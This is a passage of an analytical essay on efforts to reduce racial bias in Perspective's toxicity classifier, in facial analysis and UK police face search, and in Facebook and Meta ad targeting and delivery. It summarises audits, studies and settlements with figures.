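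About 9.6% of comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). A model that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would therefore often be right on the training data. The data contained too few friendly uses of the word for the model to learn that context matters.

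The same calculation gives only about 11% for "black", close to the average. The data linked toxicity much more strongly to words for sexual orientation than to this word for race.

Dixon and colleagues corrected the data by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented words innocently. For each word, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic comments down to the overall average. They also balanced the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model might otherwise have learned only that "gay" is harmless in long texts.

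To test the correction, the team placed a wide range of identity words in fixed sentences, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all ___" (toxic). They trained each version of the model ten times and measured how unevenly it made mistakes:

False positive equality difference = Σ |*FPR* − *FPR*ₜ|

*FPR* is the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences the model wrongly classifies as toxic, and *FPR*ₜ is the same rate for sentences containing the word *t*. The sum covers all the words and, judging by the size of the totals, all ten training runs. A total of zero would mean the model made this mistake equally often for every word.

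| Model | False positive equality difference | Accuracy on ordinary comments (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 74.13 | 0.960 |
| With 4,620 random Wikipedia passages | 77.72 | 0.957 |
| With 4,620 balancing passages | 52.94 | 0.959 |

AUC is the chance that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The correction cut the unevenness by 29% with almost no loss of accuracy. The random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of text. The rate at which the model missed toxic sentences also became more even across the words.

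Still, 71% of the unevenness remained. The method also depends on people choosing which words to balance, a step Dixon and colleagues said they wanted to remove. They noted that words with many meanings, such as "black" and "white", needed a better approach.

### Harmless text in African American English

African American English is a test of how far the correction reaches, because people can write in the dialect without naming any group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, ran pairs of phrases with similar meanings through Perspective. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, and "I saw his ass yesterday", which is inoffensive in African American English, scored 95%.

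The team also trained their own classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of those in white-aligned English. Raters had labelled most tweets in that collection offensive, especially those in African American English, so a classifier could be accurate on that dialect by calling nearly everything offensive.

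Sap and colleagues ran their main test of Perspective in December 2018, after Jigsaw had developed its correction. In the two labelled collections, Perspective's scores rose with the probability that a tweet was in African American English (correlations of 0.31 and 0.45, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In two large samples of ordinary tweets, the correlations were only about 0.06 and 0.04.

Sap and colleagues did not compare Perspective before and after the correction, so their results cannot show exactly how balancing identity words affected its handling of dialect. There is little reason to expect much improvement, because a Wikipedia passage containing the word "gay" gives a classifier no examples of harmless slang. Sap and colleagues point out that earlier work on bias in hate-speech data had dealt only with explicit mentions of identity.

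"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" traced part of the filters' bias against African American English to the human raters. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, some raters were told which dialect a tweet was probably in, others were told the author's likely race, and a control group was told neither. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in both of the others.

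The experiment may overstate how much the raters' own judgement changed. The instructions also explained that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, which nearly gave raters the answer. About three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

If raters label harmless dialect as offensive, the labels need correcting, because more data labeled the same way would teach the same mistake. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all five.

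Another approach changes the training procedure. Xia et al. (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English. They report far fewer false positives. This representational fix targets the proxy itself, so it does not need a list of group names.

### Perspective and filtered training text in 2026

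Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run only until December 31, 2026, and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement.

By then Perspective was used far beyond comment sections. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw and had worked on the correction for identity words, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to check their models' output and reduce harmful training data (Tech Brew, *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023). In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training text and 61 to evaluate language models.

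Hartmann and colleagues argue that when developers use the same tool to filter training text and grade the finished model, the tool's errors can make the model look safer. Suppose Perspective marks harmless African American English as toxic. A developer who filters with it removes some of that dialect from the training text, so the finished model writes less of it. When the developer grades the model with Perspective, the model looks safer because it uses less of the dialect.

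After the early corrections, Perspective still flagged reclaimed slurs too often and missed implied hate speech. It also scored short texts without information about who wrote them or to whom. A word that is friendly between two Black friends can be a serious insult from a stranger, and retraining could not have helped a classifier distinguish the two cases when the text was identical.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a record of versions, so outsiders could not easily track whether it improved. One group of researchers used a later version to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The ranking of 37 language models in a well-known safety test also changed. Nobody will be able to repeat such comparisons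 after the shutdown. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study its errors.

### Keeping some toxic text in

Developers still commonly filter toxic text out of training data. Some critics object mainly for reasons other than dialect, arguing that a model that has rarely seen abuse may be worse at recognising it. In favour of filtering, *RealToxicityPrompts* found that later training made a model less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but that a suitable prompt could still draw it out. The paper asked whether a model can ever fully forget toxic text from its early training.

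Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should keep some toxic text in general training and remove the toxicity afterwards. They reason that a model has more concepts to represent than internal dimensions, so the directions that represent different concepts overlap. If toxicity shares a direction with something harmless, pushing the model away from toxicity damages the harmless concept too.

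The researchers measured the overlap, or entanglement, of concept *i* as the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*, where each *v* is a direction of length 1. Zero means no overlap, and 1 means two concepts lie along the same line. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern became less entangled as they added more examples of it. They inferred that a language model might separate toxicity from other concepts more cleanly if it were trained on more toxic text.

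To test this, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of text from C4 and added 4chan posts in steps, up to 25% of the total. The table compares the version trained without 4chan posts with the one trained on 10%. "Steering" shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower figures are better in every column.

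| Treatment after general training | ToxiGen: no 4chan / 10% | RealToxicityPrompts: no 4chan / 10% | Loss: no 4chan / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 / 27.45 | 29.67 / 13.02 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
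| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

ToxiGen is a set of prompts that includes toxic statements about 13 groups, among them ethnic minorities. Without treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan posts was more toxic than the other model, as expected. After any of the treatments in the table, it was less toxic than the other model.

DPO alignment training gives the clearest comparison because both models have nearly the same loss. Steering results are more mixed. Strong steering harms the 4chan-trained model's general ability more, so it is fairer to compare its medium setting (loss 2.85) with the other model's strong setting (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan-trained model does much better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

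The benefit also depended on the share of 4chan posts. Under steering, toxicity fell as the share rose to 10%, then began to rise again. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment. But they call their answer to the filtering question definitive, which is too strong for a study of one small model with two training runs for each mixture.

They also used Perspective to score toxicity, so its errors carry over into their results. They did not test covert bias, such as a lower opinion of people who write in a dialect. Since steering leaves the weights unchanged, anyone who runs the model without it gets the more toxic version, with a ToxiGen score of 49.50 instead of 41.40. That risk matters most for models whose weights the public can download.

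Li and colleagues used C4 as their clean text and added posts from a forum known for abuse, so their experiment does not show what to do about the pages that C4's blocklist wrongly removed. Restoring medical pages and harmless writing in African American English would be a different change, and it would not require a developer to accept a more toxic model first.

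## Facial analysis: retraining after published error rates

Outside researchers measured the errors of three companies' facial analysis products, published the results under each company's name, and repeated the test after the companies released new versions. Jigsaw, by contrast, tested its own correction to its toxicity classifier. The facial analysis tests are the clearest public record of a racial gap before and after retraining.

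Facial analysis includes guessing a person's gender from a photo and deciding whether two photos show the same person. The published error rates are for guessing gender, but the police mainly use facial analysis to match photos.

### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that labels a face male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ sold this feature to developers to use in their apps. None of the three reported in its documentation how accurate the feature was on existing test sets.

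Those test sets would have hidden the problem anyway, because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined had lighter skin. The researchers therefore built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

"Gender Shades" grouped the faces by skin type instead of race because people who identify as Black in the US have many different skin tones and racial categories vary between countries. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. "Lighter" meant types I to III and "darker" meant types IV to VI. The table shows the error rates from spring 2017.

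| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM and Face++ did only moderately better on darker-skinned women than a coin toss, which would have an error rate of 50%. These women accounted for 21% of the test set but at least 61% of each product's errors.

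Differences in photo quality could not fully explain the gap, although the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by separately analyzing the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed the widest range of skin types. On these, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The other two products also did worst on darker-skinned women.

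The remaining explanation, as with Google Photos, is too few suitable training photos. Buolamwini and Gebru add that darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, so skin colour itself may not have caused the errors.

### The new versions

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then. IBM took 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ took about 190. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos, neither of which the first audit had covered.

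| Product | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Microsoft nearly closed the gap. IBM halved its error rate but still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women continued to have the highest error rate of any group in all five products. Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

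The difference between the named and unnamed companies suggests that publicity prompted the improvement, but doesn't prove it. Nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too.

The companies disclosed little about what they had changed. IBM wrote that "AI systems are only as effective as the data they're trained on", and Microsoft and Kairos made similar statements. They did not make clear what the new training data contained or whether they had also changed the training method or the model's design. Retraining on more varied faces is therefore the most likely explanation, but it is not documented.

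The new models must have been better at telling men and women apart, because error rates fell for both. The rate for men fell by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. If a company had reduced its errors on women only by moving the cut-off between "male" and "female", its software would have labelled more men as women.

The researchers left out faces for which a product gave no answer, so a product could still have improved its score by giving no answer for difficult faces. A similar exclusion made a large difference to IBM's own figures. IBM built a copy of the test set and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured, but it counted only answers in which the software's confidence was above 99%. In the 2017 test, the software's confidence was close to 100% for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 75% for darker-skinned women,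 so a rule like IBM's removes more of the women who are hard for the software to classify.

### Beyond the benchmark

Official portraits are easy to analyze because the sitters face the camera and the lighting is usually good. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photos. They had not given the companies the test set before the follow-up, but their paper described it in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it, so the companies may have tuned their models to portraits of this kind. Testing the models on a second balanced set, with different people and ordinary snapshots, would help to show whether they did. Raji and Buolamwini left that for future work.

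Even complete success at gender classification may not carry over to face recognition. A model can be good at telling women from men and still be poor at telling one woman from another, which face recognition requires.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 facial recognition algorithms, covering a majority of the industry. In one-to-one matching, where the software decides whether two photos show the same person, a *false positive* is a match between two different people. False positives were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm, and the rates were often highest for African American women.

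NIST's results show that an algorithm with a low error rate on gender classification still needs to be tested on recognition. They do not show that the gender retraining's improvement did not carry over to recognition, because NIST did not compare algorithms from before and after the retraining.

Facial recognition has improved since. In February 2026, researchers who study public attitudes to the technology reported in The Conversation (*Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*) that the top 16 algorithms on NIST's leaderboard each miss fewer than 1% of true matches when false positives are held at 0.3%. They argue that lower accuracy on non-white faces is no longer a problem in the systems used in the UK, the US and some other countries.

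The leaderboard figures, like Microsoft's 6.3% in 2017, are averages over everyone tested. They show that the best algorithms have become very accurate, but they could still hide a racial gap in false positives. The researchers also cite a 99% success rate for the system British police use to search their databases. That figure measures how often a search finds someone who is in the database, while the system's racial gap appears in searches for people who are not.

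### The British police database

Since 2013, police in the UK have been able to compare a photo of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera or a phone, with photos taken of people in custody. The Police National Database holds about 19 million of these, and police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The search software, made by Cognitec, gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns the custody photos that score above a set threshold.

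*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that the Home Office commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The test used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photos with equal numbers of white, Asian and Black people. In half of the roughly 7,400 searches, the database also held a photo of the volunteer. In the rest, it did not, so any result was a false match.

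| Threshold | False matches: white / Asian / Black | Correct matches: white / Asian / Black |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 91.3% / 97.9% / 86.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% / 0.2% / 0.6% | 96.9% / 99.2% / 96.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% / 4.0% / 5.5% | 98.7% / 99.4% / 99.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% / 18.6% / 23.7% | 99.1% / 100.0% / 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% / 43.7% / 51.0% | 99.7% / 100.0% / 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points, but the difference from Black men is too large to be due to chance.

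A false match can harm the person whose custody photo appears in the results, who is usually of the same ethnic group and gender as the unknown person in the searched photo. It does no direct harm to the unknown person.

### What a threshold can change

Raising the threshold is a suppression fix because it doesn't change the model's scores. Suppose the software scores photos of two different women at 0.83 and two photos of the same woman, one of them blurred, at 0.87. A threshold of 0.80 returns both pairs, 0.85 returns only the correct pair, and 0.90 returns neither. If the scores were reversed, no threshold could accept the correct pair and reject the wrong one.

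For each group, let *F*(*t*) be the share of searches that give a false match at threshold *t*, and *C*(*t*) the share that find the right person. Both fall as *t* rises. Changing the threshold selects a different point on each group's curves, but only a change to the model can move the curves themselves.

The laboratory's figures show that the fix is limited because the software is worse at telling Black people apart than white people. For white people, a threshold of 0.80 gives 0.04% false matches and 98.7% correct ones. No threshold does as well for Black people. At 0.85 or above, the software finds at most 96.8% of them, and at 0.85 or below, at least 0.6% of searches give a false match.

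For Asian people, the threshold explains much more of the gap. At 0.90 the software finds 97.9% of them with no false matches, slightly better than its result for white people at 0.85. The police could take advantage of this by setting a separate threshold for each group, but they would first have to decide an unknown person's ethnicity from a photo.

On the laboratory's photos, a single threshold of 0.85 was still a good compromise. The remaining differences in false matches were not statistically significant, and the software found almost the same share of Black and white people. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the last false matches but made the software miss more Black people (13.1%) than white people (8.7%).

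Real police searches are harder than the test. The volunteers' photos were large and mostly clear, while a blurred image from a security camera will often score lower even when compared with a photo of the right person. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, so each search has many more chances to match a lookalike. The laboratory warned that police might need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

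### The reversal

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The change significantly reduced the bias, according to the council's own documents, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision.

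The fix lasted only weeks, according to two accounts. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to a month after the order. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later official inspection, dates both the announcement and the reversal to November 2024.

The fall from 56% to 14% covers all potential matches, right and wrong, so it does not show how many useful leads the police lost. On a large database, many of the lost matches may have been lookalikes. To find out, the council would have needed to check how many of them had led to the right person.

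The police have a reasonable argument for a low threshold. They treat a match as a lead, not as evidence, and a trained operator and then an investigator must compare the faces before anyone acts. Rejecting a wrong match takes an officer a few minutes, while a missed match may leave a serious crime unsolved. But the argument depends on officers making these checks well, on faces that the software has selected for looking alike. If the threshold is the same for everyone, more of the innocent people who depend on the officers' judgement will be Black or Asian.

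The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office says that when a person is in the database, the software finds them in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, overall success reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where the racial gap in false matches is large.

### Since December 2025

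The Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's results on 4 December 2025. The next day the data-protection regulator complained that it had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)).

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* credited the police with taking steps on algorithm bias but said they must do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests. Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to confirm a match through further enquiries. According to Biometric Update, about a third of officers did not know that a match does not meet the legal standard for identifying someone. These findings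 weaken the argument that human checks make a low threshold safe.

The inspectors could not say for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes one mistaken match that led police to arrest Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he says he has never visited. One case cannot show whether a fairer algorithm would have avoided the mistake, since every algorithm makes some false matches.

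The longer-term remedy is to replace the model. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia and says police can use it at settings with no significant demographic variation. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the Home Office first expected to bring the algorithm into use in 2026, but later planned to make it available in 2027. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that police have meanwhile continued to use the old algorithm at biased settings.

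"No significant variation" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. The Cognitec algorithm also showed no significant variation in false matches at a threshold of 0.85, but police forces rejected that threshold because it returned too few results. The new algorithm will be an improvement if it finds many more of the right people at a threshold where false matches are equally rare for every group, including on poor images from real cases.

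This needs checking because a new model can be much better for everyone and still keep the old gap, as happened with an earlier replacement. When the Home Office updated the search algorithm in 2021, correct matches rose sevenfold in its tests, according to Wilding and Boffey. False positives were still more common for women than for men, and performance still varied between racial groups.

The direction of the gap can also change with the software. Essex Police used a live system from another company, Corsight, to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that a Cambridge University study found the system significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other groups. The National Physical Laboratory also found that it identified Black men correctly more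 often than white men, but judged the difference too small to be significant.

### Accuracy and justice

The Essex result raises an objection to the whole effort to improve accuracy. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, pointed out that an offender walking past those cameras was more likely to be caught if he was Black. Even a system that is equally accurate for everyone can be unjust if the police use it mainly on some groups, and retraining the model does not change whom they choose to search for. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments, which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face-recognition searches.

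Other objections concern consent and law. To improve its software after the first audit, IBM collected faces from photos that people had posted on Flickr, without asking whether they wanted to help train face recognition. Big Brother Watch complains that British police search millions of custody photos that they hold unlawfully. It accepts that such searches may have a place if the law limits them as it limits the use of DNA and fingerprints. Critics also object to gender classification itself, because software that offers only "male" and "female" may mislabel transgender people however well it is trained.

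Even if correct, these objections don't affect whether a fix still works on inputs that nobody used to develop or test it. Measuring error rates on new faces and new tasks can test that, but it cannot settle whether the police should run the search at all, which depends on the search's purpose, its legal limits and who bears the risk. IBM halved its error rate for darker-skinned women in 2018 and left the facial-recognition market in June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the US. Microsoft, whose product had the lowest error rates of the five, said that month that it would not let police use its facial recognition until Congress passed a law regulating it.

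## Facebook advertising: removing race and its proxies as inputs

IBM and Microsoft appear to have narrowed their racial gaps by giving their models more information about dark-skinned women. In 2019 Facebook took the opposite approach by removing personal details that its advertising tools used to choose who saw each ad.

This approach is based on *fairness through unawareness*, the principle that a model treats racial groups fairly if it does not receive race as an input. Removing race is easy to do and explain, and it stops a model from applying different rules to people because of their recorded race. It works less well when the other inputs include proxies for race.

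### How a postcode can stand in for race

Suppose a lender has approved 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants with the same finances. It trains a model on these decisions, leaving out race but keeping the postcode. Half the applicants live in North and half in South.

| Postcode | White applicants | Black applicants | Past approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 76% |
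| South | 100 | 900 | 44% |

The model gives everyone in North a score of 0.76 and everyone in South 0.44. White applicants then average 0.73 and Black applicants 0.47. A gap of about 26 percentage points remains, down from 40, even though the model has no data on anyone's race.

If a share *q* of each postcode's applicants belongs to its larger group, the fraction of the gap that remains is (2*q* − 1)². The gap disappears if postcodes are evenly mixed (*q* = 0.5) and remains in full if they are completely segregated (*q* = 1). Here *q* is 0.9, so 64% remains. Other inputs, such as surname or school, make race easier to guess. If all the inputs together identified race as accurately as postcode alone does when *q* is 0.97, 88% of the gap would remain.

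A cut-off can widen the gap between white and Black applicants. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.50, it approves 90% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants, which is twice the gap in its past decisions. Deleting the postcode as well would close the gap, but only because the model would have no inputs left and would give everyone the same score of 0.60.

### From "ethnic affinity" to Special Ad Audiences

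In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that it could run housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook banned some of these options for housing ads, but Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) reported in *Discrimination through optimization* that advertisers could still get the same result in other ways.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in March 2018, and the two sides settled a year later. Facebook agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender and certain kinds of location. Removing such options is a sensible suppression fix because a landlord who wants to keep out Black tenants doesn't need a biased model if the advertising menu lets him exclude them, and retraining a model would not change his intentions.

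The settlement also covered Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audiences. The new tool could consider a user's country, region, profession and field of study, but not age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, "interested in" or postcode. The list of excluded inputs does not name race, but it includes postcode and school, which can both be proxies for race.

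### What the new tool left in place

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the change made audiences less skewed. They built lists of people from public voter records in New York and North Carolina, so they knew each list's make-up. They gave the same list to both tools, asked each tool for an audience of 1% of US users, and compared the results.

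For gender and age, the researchers ran a plain ad for Google's search engine and used Facebook's figures on who saw it. When the source list contained only men, the Lookalike audience was over 99% male and the Special Ad audience over 95%. A list of only women produced audiences that were 96.1% and 91.2% female, respectively. Age carried over just as strongly. Lists of people aged 18 to 24 led to audiences with an average age of about 22 under both tools, and lists of people over 65 led to averages between 57 and 63.

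Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the team had to estimate it. Facebook tells advertisers roughly how many people an ad could reach in a day. In one example, an ad could reach 81,000 people on a large list of white voters and 397,000 people in a Lookalike audience. When the team excluded the listed white voters from the Lookalike audience, its reach fell by 37,000, so it must have contained about 46% of the reachable voters on the list. The table gives this kind of estimate for each tool, using lists of voters in North Carolina.

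| Starting list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 10,000 Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 white voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 white voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this run, removing the inputs did not reduce the racial skew. For the Black list, the difference between the two groups grew from 45 to 50 percentage points. When the team repeated the test with 20 lists for each race, the new tool was slightly less skewed than the old one.

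The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on gender and age. Most people in the audiences were not in the voter records, so their race was unknown. Sapiezynski and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

The researchers also tested the tool as an employer might use it, running a job ad to an audience it built from a list of Facebook's own employees. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the ad, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. An employer could easily have chosen this tool believing it would prevent such a skew.

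Facebook had removed the inputs but kept the task of finding people like those on the list. If everyone on a list is white, the tool can use any behaviour that is more common among white users to find similar people. Several weak clues can also reveal race together even if none does alone, so a complete list of proxies is hard to write. The team did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or of building the tool badly.

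### Skewed delivery of neutrally targeted ads

Even if an advertiser targeted a perfectly balanced audience, the group who saw the ad might still have been unbalanced, because Facebook chooses which members of the audience see it. Each time a user reaches an ad space, Facebook runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. The result depends on how much each advertiser will pay and how relevant Facebook's software expects each ad to be.

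The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of enabling discrimination, and Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that ad delivery contributed to discrimination. Ali and colleagues provided some evidence by spending more than $8,500 on test ads. They targeted the same audience each time and changed only the ad or its budget.

Their job ads reached very different audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 72% white and 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Black users made up from about 51% to over 72% of the audience for their housing ads. These figures come from the team's own ads and are not averages for Facebook.

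The budget also affected who saw an ad. The audience for identical ads was over 55% men when the budget was very low and under 45% men when it was high, probably because other advertisers were bidding more for women.

To test whether users' reactions caused the skew, the team made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently. Software must therefore have been classifying the images and predicting who would be interested, and at least part of the skew came from those predictions rather than from users' responses.

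Relevance is a reasonable aim for most advertising, such as ads for golf clubs, but for job and housing ads it means that people may never hear of an opening because users like them have clicked less often on similar ads. The 2019 change to audience selection did not affect this stage. Sapiezynski and colleagues confirmed this using a Special Ad audience built from random users. Of the people shown ads for supermarket jobs, 72% were women, and of those shown ads for jobs in artificial intelligence, 66% were men.

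### The Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, and immediately settled the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, this was the first case in which the United States challenged algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing ads. The complaint covered the targeting options, the lookalike tool and ad delivery. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the highest the law allowed.

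Meta also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. VRS compares the people who could have seen a housing ad with the people who did, and adjusts delivery while the ad is running.

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta describe the method in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates race from surname and postcode with a formula based on US census data. It does this for batches of users, adds random noise to protect their privacy, and keeps only the totals for each ad. The method therefore uses postcodes to measure bias, although Facebook had removed them from its lookalike tool in 2019.

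For each racial group *g*, let *E*(*g*) be its share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads its members usually see, and let *D*(*g*) be its share of the times this ad appeared on a screen (its impressions). Meta defines an ad's variance as

Variance = ½ Σ |*E*(*g*) − *D*(*g*)|

Suppose the eligible audience is 30% Black, 20% Hispanic, 40% white and 10% other, but those groups receive 15%, 15%, 60% and 10% of the impressions. The variance is ½ × (15 + 5 + 20 + 0) = 20%, so Meta would have to move a fifth of the impressions between groups to match the eligible audience.

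VRS works by changing bids. An ad's value in the auction is roughly the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. For example, a hypothetical housing ad with a $10 bid, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.05 has a value of 0.25, so it loses to an ad with a value of 0.30. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the housing ad's value rises to 0.35 and it wins. VRS can also lower the bid for users from groups that have already seen the ad too often.

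The VRS program that decides when to adjust a bid never receives the user's race. It receives a numerical summary of the user's past activity and the direction of the ad's current imbalance. In training, its reward rises when impressions go to groups that have had too few and falls when they go to groups that have had too many. To increase that reward, it has to learn which patterns of activity are more common in each group. VRS therefore reduces the skew by using the kind of proxies that made Special Ad Audiences fail.

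### Compliance and an outside test

The settlement required an outside reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers housing ads with at least 300 impressions from May to August 2024.

| Characteristic | Highest variance allowed | Share of ads required to comply | Share that complied |
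|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, but about one housing ad in six still had a racial variance above 10%. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and could not check them against individual records. It also found, using artificial data, that the results depend on the estimated probability Meta requires before counting a person in a racial group. Meta requires 50%, which Guidehouse considered reasonable.

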